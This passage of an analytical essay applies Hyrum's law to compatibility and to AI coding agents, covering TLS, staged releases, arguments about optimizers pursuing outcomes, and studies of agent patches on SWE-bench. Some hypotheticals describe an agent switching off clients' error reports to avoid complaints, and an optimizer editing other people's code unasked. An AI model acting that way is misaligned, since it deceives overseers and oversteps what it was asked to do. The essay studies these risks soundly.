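The post recommends making such a promise when leaving the behavior open brings no benefit. That seems right for test order, where leaving it open brought little benefit. For a set, it would usually be poor advice, because promising today's order would mean keeping today's hash function. O'Reilly's chapter similarly warns against simply adopting a service's current performance as its target, because engineers may then need heroic efforts to maintain that performance and be unable to improve it without a major redesign.

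A promise in a shared standard also binds other providers. The draft requiring a set order for DNS records would apply to every DNS server, including those whose clients never had trouble.

### Preserving everything

Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux project, insists that a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, must not break a program that worked with the old one. If it does, kernel developers treat this as a bug in the kernel and repair or undo the change, even if the program relied on undocumented behavior. The rule protects only the programs people run on Linux, so developers can reorganize code inside the kernel as long as those programs keep working.

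In practice, users enforce the rule by complaining. Feathers observes that any project with users has this mechanism built in, and that users can impose compatibility a provider never wanted. He regards compatibility as a choice. Microsoft kept MS-DOS alive for decades to keep its customers, while Apple under Steve Jobs broke compatibility with its old systems to start fresh.

Preserving all existing behavior means keeping the defects too, which leads to the bug-for-bug compatibility that Wright described. New code gets more complicated, and newcomers have to learn why the odd parts are there.

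TLS 1.3 ended up preserving a good deal. Its designers put back fields that they had removed as useless, including an empty one for compression, and made the first messages look like TLS 1.2. Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, tested the disguise on a 2% sample of people using the American English test version of Firefox. In the background, each browser tried to fetch a small file from Gmail up to five times with each version of TLS, and a version counted as working if any attempt succeeded. About 161,000 browsers completed the experiment:

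| Version | Browsers that never got through |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 1.58% |
| TLS 1.3 as drafted | about 2.9% |
| TLS 1.3 disguised as TLS 1.2 | 1.63% |

The difference between the first and last rows is small enough to be chance. The middle figure is approximate because the counts behind it are slightly inconsistent, but any plausible correction leaves it near 2.9%. The test also counted a connection as working if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so it missed occasional failures. Still, the disguise clearly prevented most of the failures, and Cloudflare later reported that Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 had turned TLS 1.3 on for everyone. The disguise did not weaken the cryptography, but the new protocol now carries fields that exist only for compatibility with old equipment.

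### Finding the dependent clients

A provider that can run its clients' code can check directly for dependence on unpromised behavior. Google keeps most of its code in a single shared repository, so the team responsible for a library can change it and run the tests of other teams that use it. Google's engineers found the tests that relied on hash order this way.

The Rust programming language has a tool called Crater for testing proposed compiler changes. It compiles a large collection of public Rust packages with both the current compiler and the proposed one, and can run their tests as well. Developers then investigate the packages that worked before and now fail. They can withdraw the change or help update the affected packages before ordinary users get the new compiler.

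Testing many clients makes up for some of the weakness of their tests. In the study mentioned earlier, tests caught only 47% of the faults that researchers planted in direct dependencies. But if a change breaks ten clients, and each one's tests independently have a 47% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one test fails is 99.8%. If the change breaks only one client, that client's tests will probably miss it.

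The bigger gap is code that the provider can't run. Google can test its own programs but not its customers', and Crater can't test a company's private Rust code. Private programs may also differ from public ones in ways that matter. For example, they may be older or contain shortcuts that their programmers would avoid in public code.

### Releasing to a few users first

A provider that doesn't know who its clients are can still limit how many of them a mistake affects. In a *staged release*, the provider gives the change to a small share of users first. If nothing goes wrong, it extends the change to more users. Otherwise, it restores the old version. Chrome and Firefox found the faulty middleboxes this way, although nobody had a list of them.

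How much a small stage reveals depends on how rare the dependence is. Suppose that a service has 10 million users, and the provider picks 1% of them at random for the first stage:

| Users who depend on the old behavior | Broken by a full release | Chance that the first stage includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10% |

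A provider can include affected users in the first stage and still miss the problem. In Rescorla's experiment, 1.58% of browsers failed even with the old version. At that rate, about 1,580 of the 100,000 users in the first stage would have failures anyway. Chance alone would move that number by about 40 either way, so ten extra failures would be too few to notice. To detect them, the provider would need to compare the same users before and after, as Rescorla did, or hear from someone who had worked out what was wrong.

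Releasing a change in stages is of little use if the provider moves to the next stage before complaints about the last one arrive. Cloudflare gradually released its change to the order of DNS records, but the new version had reached 90% of servers by the time the company declared an incident.

Automatic reversal can cause its own problems. When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers dropped the connection. Most browsers then retried with an older version, and if necessary with SSLv3, the predecessor of TLS. Sullivan explains that a browser could not tell a faulty server from an attacker faking a failure, so an attacker could force a connection down to SSLv3 even if both sides supported something better. In October 2014, Bodo Möller published the POODLE attack, which could reveal encrypted information sent over SSLv3. Few connections would normally have used SSLv3, but the automatic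 retry put most of the web at risk.

The faulty servers had also come to depend on the retry, because they worked only when browsers tried again. Firefox removed the retry in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, once most of those servers had been repaired.

DNS had the same problem with an extension called EDNS. Some servers couldn't handle it, so resolvers retried without it, and the servers went unfixed. Thomson and Pauly describe how DNS operators eventually agreed to drop the workaround together on a set day in 2019. This took an enormous amount of coordination, and a small number of servers became unreachable for most users.

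### Rewriting the code with AI

A program can randomize its hash function with a single random number, but varying the rest of its unpromised behavior would mean rewriting the program repeatedly, which used to be far too expensive. *Intentional instability* (2025), an unsigned essay, proposes having an AI rewrite the program from its contract each time the provider needs a new version, deliberately changing whatever the contract leaves open.

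The essay's example is a function that looks for repeated markers in a file. If it finds any, it must produce an error message that mentions all of them, but the exact wording is unspecified. An AI that writes the function has to choose some wording, and sooner or later a client will start extracting the markers from the message. If the wording changes in every version, that client will soon break, and its programmer will learn not to rely on the wording.

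The essay concedes that this can be very hostile to users, who often have good reasons for depending on a behavior. It suggests two gentler uses. A provider could test its customers' code against several AI-written variants, which would extend what NonDex does with handwritten models of 31 methods to any interface with a contract. A provider could also vary a behavior to find out who objects, and then promise the version that users need. In the example, it could supply the repeated markers as a separate list so that users don't have to search the error message for them.

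Testing with variants looks more promising than shipping them. The essay reports no trials, and each rewrite could break a promise that the tests don't cover. A customer who reports a bug may find that the code containing it no longer exists. If the same AI writes every version, the versions may also share behaviors that nobody told it to vary, and clients can come to depend on those.

### Clients that nobody hears from

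Shuffling, staged releases and planned outages can affect clients the provider has never heard of, but they help only if someone who can act on the failure learns of it. The owner of a printer that stops working will probably call the printer's manufacturer, not the people who designed TLS. Some failures also prevent their own reporting. For example, a device that can no longer look up domain names can't reach the server that collects error reports.

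A two-week trial of a change won't catch a failure in a program that runs once a year to close a company's accounts. By the time that program fails, the provider has made many other changes, and newer clients may depend on the new behavior. Restoring the old behavior could then break those clients.

Some effects remain after the provider reverses a change. Disabling SSLv3 stopped the POODLE attack, but it could not restore the secrecy of any message an attacker had already read. The provider has to prevent such effects before the release, when it knows least about who its clients are. Anyone who used these procedures to set limits on an AI system's task would face the same difficulty.

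## Does the law rule out an optimizer confined to the contract?

Suppose the provider of the set asks an AI coding agent to make it use less memory, with the contract as the agent's only limit. If Hyrum's law holds, the agent may well break somebody's program. One might try to conclude from this that an agent must pursue results in the world outside the code to do such work well, and so nobody can build a competent agent whose task ends at the contract.

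### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The contract mentions only some of the behaviors that clients can observe.
2. Clients depend on some of the others.
3. A contract-only optimizer, whose objective and constraints mention nothing beyond the contract, treats the others as free and changes them whenever that raises its score. It therefore does harm without aiming at harm.
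4. To avoid the harm, an optimizer has to predict effects outside the code.
5. A system that developers select for avoiding the harm comes to pursue outcomes outside the code.

So nobody can confine competent software work to the contract.

This argument is a reconstruction from writers who had different purposes. Premise 1 is Lampson's point about leaky specifications, and premise 2 is Hyrum's law. Premise 3 applies a remark about incomplete objectives from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Premise 4 has no clear author. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan come close to it in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), where they describe how much unspoken context a person needs to carry out a simple request. Premise 5 adapts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced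 AI, that an AI's usefulness is hard to separate from its perseverance. They make it in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The first three premises establish the weak reading of the conclusion, that an optimizer that avoids breaking clients needs some instruction the contract doesn't contain. The strong reading adds that the optimizer must pursue results in the world, which also requires premises 4 and 5. A small example shows that someone can accept the weak reading and reject the strong one.

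### Two versions of a set

The agent has found two ways to save memory, and both keep every promise in the contract:

| Version | Memory saved | Order of results | Expected number of broken clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | As before | 0 |
| B | 3 units | Changed | 1,000 |

The set might have 10 million clients, for example, of which one in 10,000 depends on the order.

A contract-only optimizer looks at the memory saved and picks B.

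An optimizer that weighs outcomes subtracts a penalty *c* for each client it expects to break. If it expects version B to break 1,000 clients, version A scores 2 and B scores 3 − 1,000*c*, so it picks A when *c* is more than 0.001. If *c* is 0.01, B scores −7. But the choice depends on the forecast. If the optimizer overlooks most of the dependent clients and expects B to break only 50, B scores 2.5 and the optimizer picks it.

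Now suppose the provider tells the optimizer not to change any observable behavior unless asked. The provider asked it to change memory use, not the order, so it rejects B and picks A. It doesn't need to predict anything or even be told that the set has clients.

When nobody depends on the order, this rule wastes a unit of memory. Even version A probably changes the running time a little and shifts some line numbers in error messages, so an optimizer that followed the rule literally would have to reject A too and leave the code alone. Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviors count, perhaps the order, the error text without its line numbers, and the running time to within 10%. A client that depends on any other behavior is still at risk.

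Choosing that list takes some knowledge of what clients tend to rely on, but a person can supply it when writing the instruction. The optimizer then only has to compare the new version's behavior with the old one's. Its constraint includes behavior that the contract never promised, so it is not a contract-only optimizer, and the weak conclusion stands. But it doesn't pursue anything outside the code, so it is a counterexample to the strong conclusion.

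### Variables left out of the objective

According to Russell, when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of the others, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

For example, suppose the contract promises nothing about speed. An optimizer that has to save memory could keep the contents of the set compressed and unpack them every time a client looks for "carrot". A lookup might then take thousands of times longer. The objective doesn't reward slowness itself, but nothing in it stops the optimizer from sacrificing nearly all of the program's speed to save memory.

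No order of the set is more extreme than another, so the optimizer takes whichever order comes with the most compact table. That is enough to break the grocer's front page, so premise 3 can hold even where Russell's remark about extremes does not apply. Suppose a library has 50 unpromised behaviors, and each candidate version has an independent 95% chance of preserving each one, regardless of how much memory it saves. The version that saves the most memory has about an 8% chance of preserving all 50.

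Russell's claim does not hold for every objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that the claim is probably true when maximizing something drives the variables to unusual values, but finds it less clear when they only have to reach plausible ones. If the provider asks for a saving of at least 2 units, an agent that finds version A first can stop there, but so can an agent that finds B first. A modest target therefore gives the agent less reason to change the order but does not prevent it from doing so.

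A review published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, describes a mathematical version of the worry. Roughly, the theorem is that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some of the available options are arbitrarily bad. The reviewer considered the topic important but the assumptions quite strong. The theorem is also about optimal agents, so it has little bearing on an agent that tries a dozen edits and keeps the best.

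Such an agent may be conservative without being told to be. Programmers usually start from the existing code and change a few lines, and an agent that has learned from their work may do the same. Most unpromised behavior then survives, so "whenever" in premise 3 is too strong. But this protection weakens as the search gets longer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a version that scores higher because it saves more memory by changing the order, the chance of finding at least one is about 10% after ten attempts and 95% after 300.

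Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI that settles for little would be safe. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they argue that a lazy but very capable AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working one to do the job. They are writing about machines smarter than people, but something similar could happen with ordinary tools. An agent satisfied with 2 units might start an automatic tuning program because that takes less effort than rewriting the table by hand. The program would try thousands of versions, and nothing would make it stop at A.

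### A fuller contract

The provider could also give the optimizer a fuller contract, or rely on it to read the existing one sensibly. Schneier and Raghavan point out that people routinely interpret each other's requests sensibly. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to add that the friend shouldn't snatch a cup from a stranger. Nobody could write down every such condition, but a competent person knows enough about the situation to guess the unstated ones, or else asks.

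They distinguish two ways an AI agent can get this wrong. It may take a request too literally, for instance by buying a coffee plantation. Or it may pursue the intended goal but disregard the harm it does along the way, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to get a seat on a sold-out flight. They compare the second kind of agent to the golem of Jewish folklore, and propose to measure both failures by asking whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

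The contract-only optimizer that picks version B resembles the golem, because it does save the memory. But the reasonable-person test is clear in the airline case and much less clear in the case of the set. Google had good reasons to shuffle its hash maps, and specialists still disagree about Cloudflare's DNS answers. Asking the provider may not help, since the provider doesn't know who depends on what.

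*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) raises a more general objection to relying on a fuller contract. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper argues that developers can't fully translate what they want into a formal objective, and that training introduces further errors even when the objective is good. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gaps, nobody can tell the harmless ones from those that strong optimization will turn into failures. The paper therefore calls for a principled limit on how hard general-purpose systems optimize.

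This seems to be a good argument against expecting a complete contract, but an incomplete one can still prevent a lot of damage. Two extra clauses, one on the order of hash-based sets and maps and one on the order of a Java class's fields, would have covered 245 (89%) of the 275 failing tests that Zhang and colleagues collected. The share would be lower if NonDex also varied timing and error text, but a few behaviors still seem to account for much of the dependence, and a provider can probably find out which ones.

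### Testing instead of predicting

Premise 4 leaves out trial and error. An agent could run the tests of public client programs against version B, as Crater does for changes to the Rust compiler, and discard B if some fail. The provider could also release B in stages and restore the old version if clients complain. In both cases, somebody observes the effects instead of having to predict them.

The difficulty is that the agent can't test every client. Suppose that only 10,000 of the set's 10 million clients have public tests, and that on average one of those 10,000 depends on the order. If that client's tests have a 47% chance of catching the change, as with the planted faults, the chance that at least one test fails is about three in eight. More often than not, version B will pass every test and then break about 1,000 programs.

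A staged release would catch some of those breaks later, but it can't undo a harm such as a leaked password. To know whether trial and error is safe, someone has to predict what could go wrong in the world and whether it could be reversed.

The prediction can be crude, though, and the optimizer doesn't have to make it. A provider might require a person to approve any change to code that handles passwords or deletes data, and let everything else go through tests and a staged release. The people who run the release need to know about printers that nobody updates and programs that run once a year, but the optimizer that compacts the table doesn't. This leaves a modest form of premise 4, that somebody has to foresee any harm that neither tests nor reversal can deal with.

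### From avoiding harm to pursuing outcomes

Premise 5 is the step that would take the argument from a careful programmer to a system with aims in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. They explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that how well someone predicts is fairly easy to check, while steering has a degree of freedom that prediction lacks. For example, one optimizer can use the forecast that B will break 1,000 clients to avoid B, and a saboteur can use the same forecast to choose B.

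Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* that training adds the steering. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model according to how well it does at a task, and after that, they write, its outputs are no longer pure predictions. In their example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but will often steer the joke to a different punchline because of its training.

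Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever a release brings no complaints from clients. The agent can earn the reward by keeping the order of the set, rewriting the clients' programs, or switching off their error reports. The reward is the same in each case, so training doesn't favor the first method unless the developers watch for the others. This is the best case for premise 5. Developers have a reason to train on real-world results, because doing so would deal with the hidden clients that public tests miss.

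Two related arguments concern the difficulty of the task. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider AI systems that could automate large scientific projects. Success at such work depends on outcomes and requires overcoming new and varied obstacles, so they expect any system that succeeds to be well described as pursuing goals. Soares (2023) argues similarly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system succeeds at a long task in a surprising world by getting back on course whenever something goes wrong. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what the system does and implies nothing about its inner workings.

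Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if somebody turns the board over. Another, whom later comments call Paul, argued that a system good at finding the action that would produce the most X may be just as good at finding the one that would produce the most Y. It need not want either, and its user can redirect it with a new question.

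A third commenter said that it depends on what one counts as the system. A language model that only answers questions may have no aims that matter. If a surrounding program keeps asking the model for the next step and carries out the answers, the combination can behave as if it were pursuing a result. This seems right for coding agents. A model that writes one version of a hash function on request is close to a pure tool, while a program that calls the model repeatedly until no client fails pushes toward an outcome. An operator who wants to limit the agent's task therefore has to limit the whole loop, not just the model.

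### A forecast used as a limit

An optimizer can also use a forecast without making the forecast outcome its goal. Suppose a separate program estimates how many clients each version would break and discards any version expected to break more than ten. The optimizer then picks the remaining version that saves the most memory, so it picks A when offered A and B. Breaking no clients instead of five doesn't improve a version's score, and the optimizer does nothing when a client fails for an unrelated reason.

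But suppose it also has access to other people's code, and finds a version C. This version saves 3 units and changes the order, but it comes with edits to the clients' own programs so that they accept the new order. The forecast for C is five broken clients. With *c* still at 0.01, the choices are:

| Optimizer | Offered A and B | Offered A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-only | B | B or C, which tie |
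| Weighs outcomes | A | C |
| Uses the forecast as a limit | A | C |
| Preserves observable behavior | A | A |

The optimizer with the limit now edits strangers' programs, although nobody gave it the goal of protecting them, because the edits bring the forecast under the limit and make the extra unit of memory available. So a forecast can lead an optimizer to act on the outside world even when it is used as a constraint rather than a goal, provided such actions are among the options. If the optimizer may propose only new versions of the set, C is unavailable and it picks A. The strong conclusion therefore depends at least as much on what a system can do as on whether it can predict.

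Version C can be helpful, as when a provider updates its clients' programs with their owners' consent. But an agent asked to save memory goes well beyond that request if it updates those programs unasked.

Constraints can also change. Commenting on Barnett and Gillen's report, posted on LessWrong as *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, one reader doubted that capable agents combine pure goals with rigid rules. A constraint might refer to a concept that the system refines over time with people's feedback. For the set, the constraint could be "preserve what clients rely on", which the optimizer would understand more precisely with each complaint. It would learn more about the outside world without gaining a new goal concerning it.

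Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can make such restraint last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they consider penalizing an AI for doing more than a problem requires. They predict that this would produce a superficial fix that would fail by the time the system was capable enough to, say, cure cancer, because "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than "push a little, but not too much". They also expect companies not to try, because persistent agents make more money, and report that AI labs have retrained models that acted a bit lazy.

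Yet they allow that an AI could in theory serve only as an extension of its user's will. On their account, premise 5 is therefore a prediction about what training tends to produce, and does not follow from the nature of the work. The prediction mainly concerns superintelligent machines and tasks like curing diseases, and it is unclear how far it extends to making a set more compact. One critic of their book, in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, accepts the division into prediction and steering and finds Barnett and Gillen's model coherent, but has very different intuitions about which tasks would require a dangerous AI. The critic admits that neither side can do much more than offer comparisons.

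### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the opposing view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service is much like an interface with a contract, and Drexler urges readers to focus on what services do rather than how they work inside.

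Drexler thinks stronger optimization can make an AI system less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption. Optimizing a race car for speed leaves it unable to carry passengers. Optimizing an AI system to do one job efficiently likewise removes any ability the job doesn't need, including the ability to make elaborate plans about the rest of the world. If the system's objective is limited in space, time and scope, effects outside those limits add nothing to its score, so optimization doesn't favor causing them.

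That is a good answer to the strong conclusion, but it doesn't protect the grocer. The contract-only optimizer fits the description exactly. It optimizes only for memory and breaks the 1,000 clients even though doing so adds nothing to its score. Drexler recognizes the general problem and adds a second condition, that the objective should penalize unintended effects that matter to people. Under that condition, stronger optimization will tend to reduce the harm.

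In the example, the price is *c*, and the optimizer still needs a forecast to multiply it by. Limiting a system's knowledge to its task makes it less able to scheme, but also less able to foresee that a web shop will lose its photograph. Drexler proposes dividing the work. A separate model, trained on a large body of human opinions, would predict what people approve of, and other systems would use it to flag problems or rule out actions. Drexler therefore accepts much of premise 4, that something has to predict the effects, but rejects premise 5, because the part that predicts need not be the part that acts.

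Drexler's approach has two weak points where Hyrum's law is concerned. A model of human approval can only flag effects that it predicts, and people would probably approve of a more compact set if they didn't know about the shop. His claim that optimization strips away unneeded abilities is also less convincing now in one respect. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, but companies now build translators and coding agents on the same general language models. He later applied his services model to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, and suggested understanding AI through the way people combine systems and the services those systems provide. Because the language model itself is no longer narrow, the limits have to come from the structure around it, such as which files it may edit and which actions need approval.

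### Unbounded effects and unbounded aims

Hyrum's law concerns what happens to clients when a behavior changes, and it implies nothing about the aims of whoever changed it. An optimizer with a narrow aim can have effects that nobody can list. If an AI system aims only to save memory in a set, the consequences may still reach a newsletter's sponsor. A system that aims to change the whole world could also have no effect on it, if it runs on a sealed computer and nobody reads its output.

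Human engineers make the error in premise 3 all the time. Cloudflare's engineers in effect chose version B when their memory-saving change reordered DNS records, but nobody concludes that they were trying to break Cisco's switches. If an AI agent makes the same change for the same reason, the breakage is not evidence for or against the agent having goals of its own.

Offering the optimizer another option would be more informative than observing a single broken client. Suppose a version D saves 3.1 units and keeps the old order. A contract-only optimizer that picked B over A will switch to D because D saves slightly more, and the clients will be safe by luck. An optimizer that avoids breaking clients will also pick D, but it would have picked A over B. A saboteur will stay with B. The three can therefore be distinguished by their choices across both tests.

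An optimizer that steers toward something outside the code may still have limited aims. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without being interested in everything that might help. For example, an agent that reliably keeps clients working might repair a failing test but never try to gain control of the servers the clients run on.

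The distinction also affects what a provider should do. If an optimizer breaks clients because it has no information about them, giving it their tests and error reports will probably help. If it has learned to minimize recorded complaints, the same access gives it more ways to do so, including some that leave the clients worse off.

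## What coding agents do with behavior that the tests leave open

A coding agent seldom gets a complete contract. It usually gets a request, such as a bug report, and a project whose tests it can run, and it edits the code until the tests pass. The request and the tests serve as its working contract, but both leave gaps. For example, if the provider of the set asks an agent to save memory and no test checks the order of the results, the working contract doesn't settle whether the agent must preserve that order.

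The optimizer that chose between versions A and B was imaginary and considered only the contract. Real agents have learned from human programmers and can read the surrounding code, so researchers have to observe how they treat gaps in the contract.

### Signature changes by agents and humans

Programmers usually propose changes to an open-source project as *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers review and merge or reject. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests to Python projects by five agents (Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex) with those by humans. They kept 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests for tasks that tend to affect a program's structure, and split them into single-file patches. A tool then searched every patch for 17 kinds of change that could break a client, such as a removed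 function or a changed parameter.

The tool flagged 805 of 23,333 agent patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 human patches (7.40%). The overall figures favor the agents, but the rates differ by task:

| Task | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had the higher rate in refactoring (reorganizing code without meaning to change what it does), chores (routine upkeep) and performance work.

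The overall human rate mostly reflects new features. No other task has a human rate above 5.32%, so the average can reach 7.4% only if features account for at least 85% of the human patches. Human pull requests were also far larger, with about 36 patches each against about five for agents, so a few big changes could explain much of the difference. Some of those changes were probably deliberate, since maintainers preparing a major version may remove old functions on purpose, and may prefer to do that themselves rather than leave it to an agent. The tool does not distinguish planned removals from accidents.

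Changing a signature is harder to justify in refactoring, which is meant to preserve behavior. The comparison between agents and humans still isn't controlled, though, because nobody gave them the same code to refactor.

For Hyrum's law, the main limitation is that the tool detects only changes to signatures, like the one Ochoa and colleagues used on Java libraries. The tool also flags a changed function even if nobody calls it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about behavioral breaking changes.

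*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by the same five agents with 2,275 by humans, counting bugs of any kind. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were insignificant. But the comparison leaves out pull requests that maintainers had rejected. A project's bug records also tend to miss failures in other people's programs that relied on behavior the project never promised.

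### Patches that pass the tests

Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified to test how agents' code behaves. It is a *benchmark*, or standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and has 500 real problems from Python projects. For each one, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including the ones that came with the human fix.

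In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches from three tools (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One patch for Django, a framework for building websites, rewrote the function that encodes data about a user's visit, and the existing decoding function could not read the result.

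Running all the tests is an easy remedy. Without it, small error rates add up over many patches. If each patch independently has a 7.8% chance of breaking something that the other tests cover, ten patches have a 56% chance of doing so at least once, and fifty have a 98% chance. Real maintenance could go better if someone notices and repairs the damage, or worse if later patches build on earlier mistakes. A benchmark that evaluates one patch at a time doesn't measure either effect.

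Wang and colleagues then looked for differences that the project's tests missed. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write new tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the human fix, or the reverse. They ran each test 20 times with each version to exclude tests that fail at random. They found a test that distinguished the two versions for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). This is a minimum, since the model may have overlooked other differences.

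They examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because neither the problem description nor the project made clear which behavior was right.

One of the undecided patches was for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a chart to a file caused an error because the program could not save the canvas, the surface on which it draws the chart. The agent's patch left the canvas out, so a chart loaded from the file had none, while the human fix kept the canvas available after loading. The only requirement in the description was that the error go away, and both patches meet it. However, a client that uses the canvas right after loading a chart fails with the agent's patch.

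If the 77 patches are typical, about one passing patch in five differs from the human fix in a way that the working contract doesn't settle. In these cases the agent has to choose what the code does. Human programmers have to choose too, and two people who fixed the same problem independently would presumably also write code that differs in places. Wang and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because they had only one human fix for each problem.

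Half of the 22 wrong patches met the request and broke something else. One was for SymPy, an algebra library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. Because of a bug, it also rejected ordinary points when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

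The agents more often did too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that had no counterpart in the human fix, while in only four it came from a change that the agent had left out. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of additional changes.

### What maintainers would accept

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each one.

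The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

That isn't an estimate of how often agents break other people's programs. The maintainers could reject a patch for breaking other code, for not solving the problem, or for being badly written even if it behaved correctly. They had to judge patches by reading them, without running the project's tests. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR doesn't claim that they couldn't have done better. The newest of the five models dates from 2025.

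Maintainers can catch problems that tests miss, because someone who has answered users' complaints for years knows some of the untested behaviors those users rely on.

### Tests that demand too much

A test can also be stricter than the request. Suppose the help desk asks for an error message when a ticket has no urgency number. The programmer who makes the change writes "missing urgency" and tests for that exact wording. An agent that writes "no urgency given" has done what the help desk asked, but it fails the test. It could pass only by guessing the wording or having seen it before.

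In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests are probably less common among problems that models usually solve, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. The count includes problems whose tests reject correct solutions for any reason, not only because they encode incidental details.

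OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro, explains why tests include incidental details. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define a standard that every correct solution would meet, which they normally have no reason to do.

METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the benchmark's tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject some correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. A problem can have an unfair test even if the patch under review is wrong for another reason. The maintainers also rejected about a third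 of the human patches, so they may have turned down some agent patches that solved the problem.

Whether a strict test is a flaw depends on whether clients already rely on the behavior. Nobody relies on the wording of an error message that doesn't exist yet, so a test that requires specific wording only rejects other correct solutions. But a test requiring CNAME records to come first would have stopped Cloudflare's change before it reached anyone, even though Neuteboom reads the standard as leaving the order open. A benchmark designer therefore has good reason to remove strict tests, while a provider with millions of clients may want to add some.

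### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working at a time. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent.

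The tests were a large part of the working contract. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all platforms, and says nobody skipped or deleted any.

He wanted a mechanical translation with as few changes in behavior as possible. As well as using tests, he had separate copies of the model compare the new code with the old. The agents therefore had something close to the instruction to preserve observable behavior, with the old program as the standard, and were not optimizing for the contract alone.

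One overly strict test gave Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The old version produced one because it ran out of *stack*, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished steps. The Rust version needed less stack, so it read the file and failed the test. This was arguably an improvement, although a client that relied on the error to reject excessively nested files would have lost that protection.

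By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions*, cases in which the new version did worse than the old one, and his team had fixed them all. He describes four:

| Situation | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the UTF-16 encoding has a stray byte at the end | Ignores the byte | Crashes |
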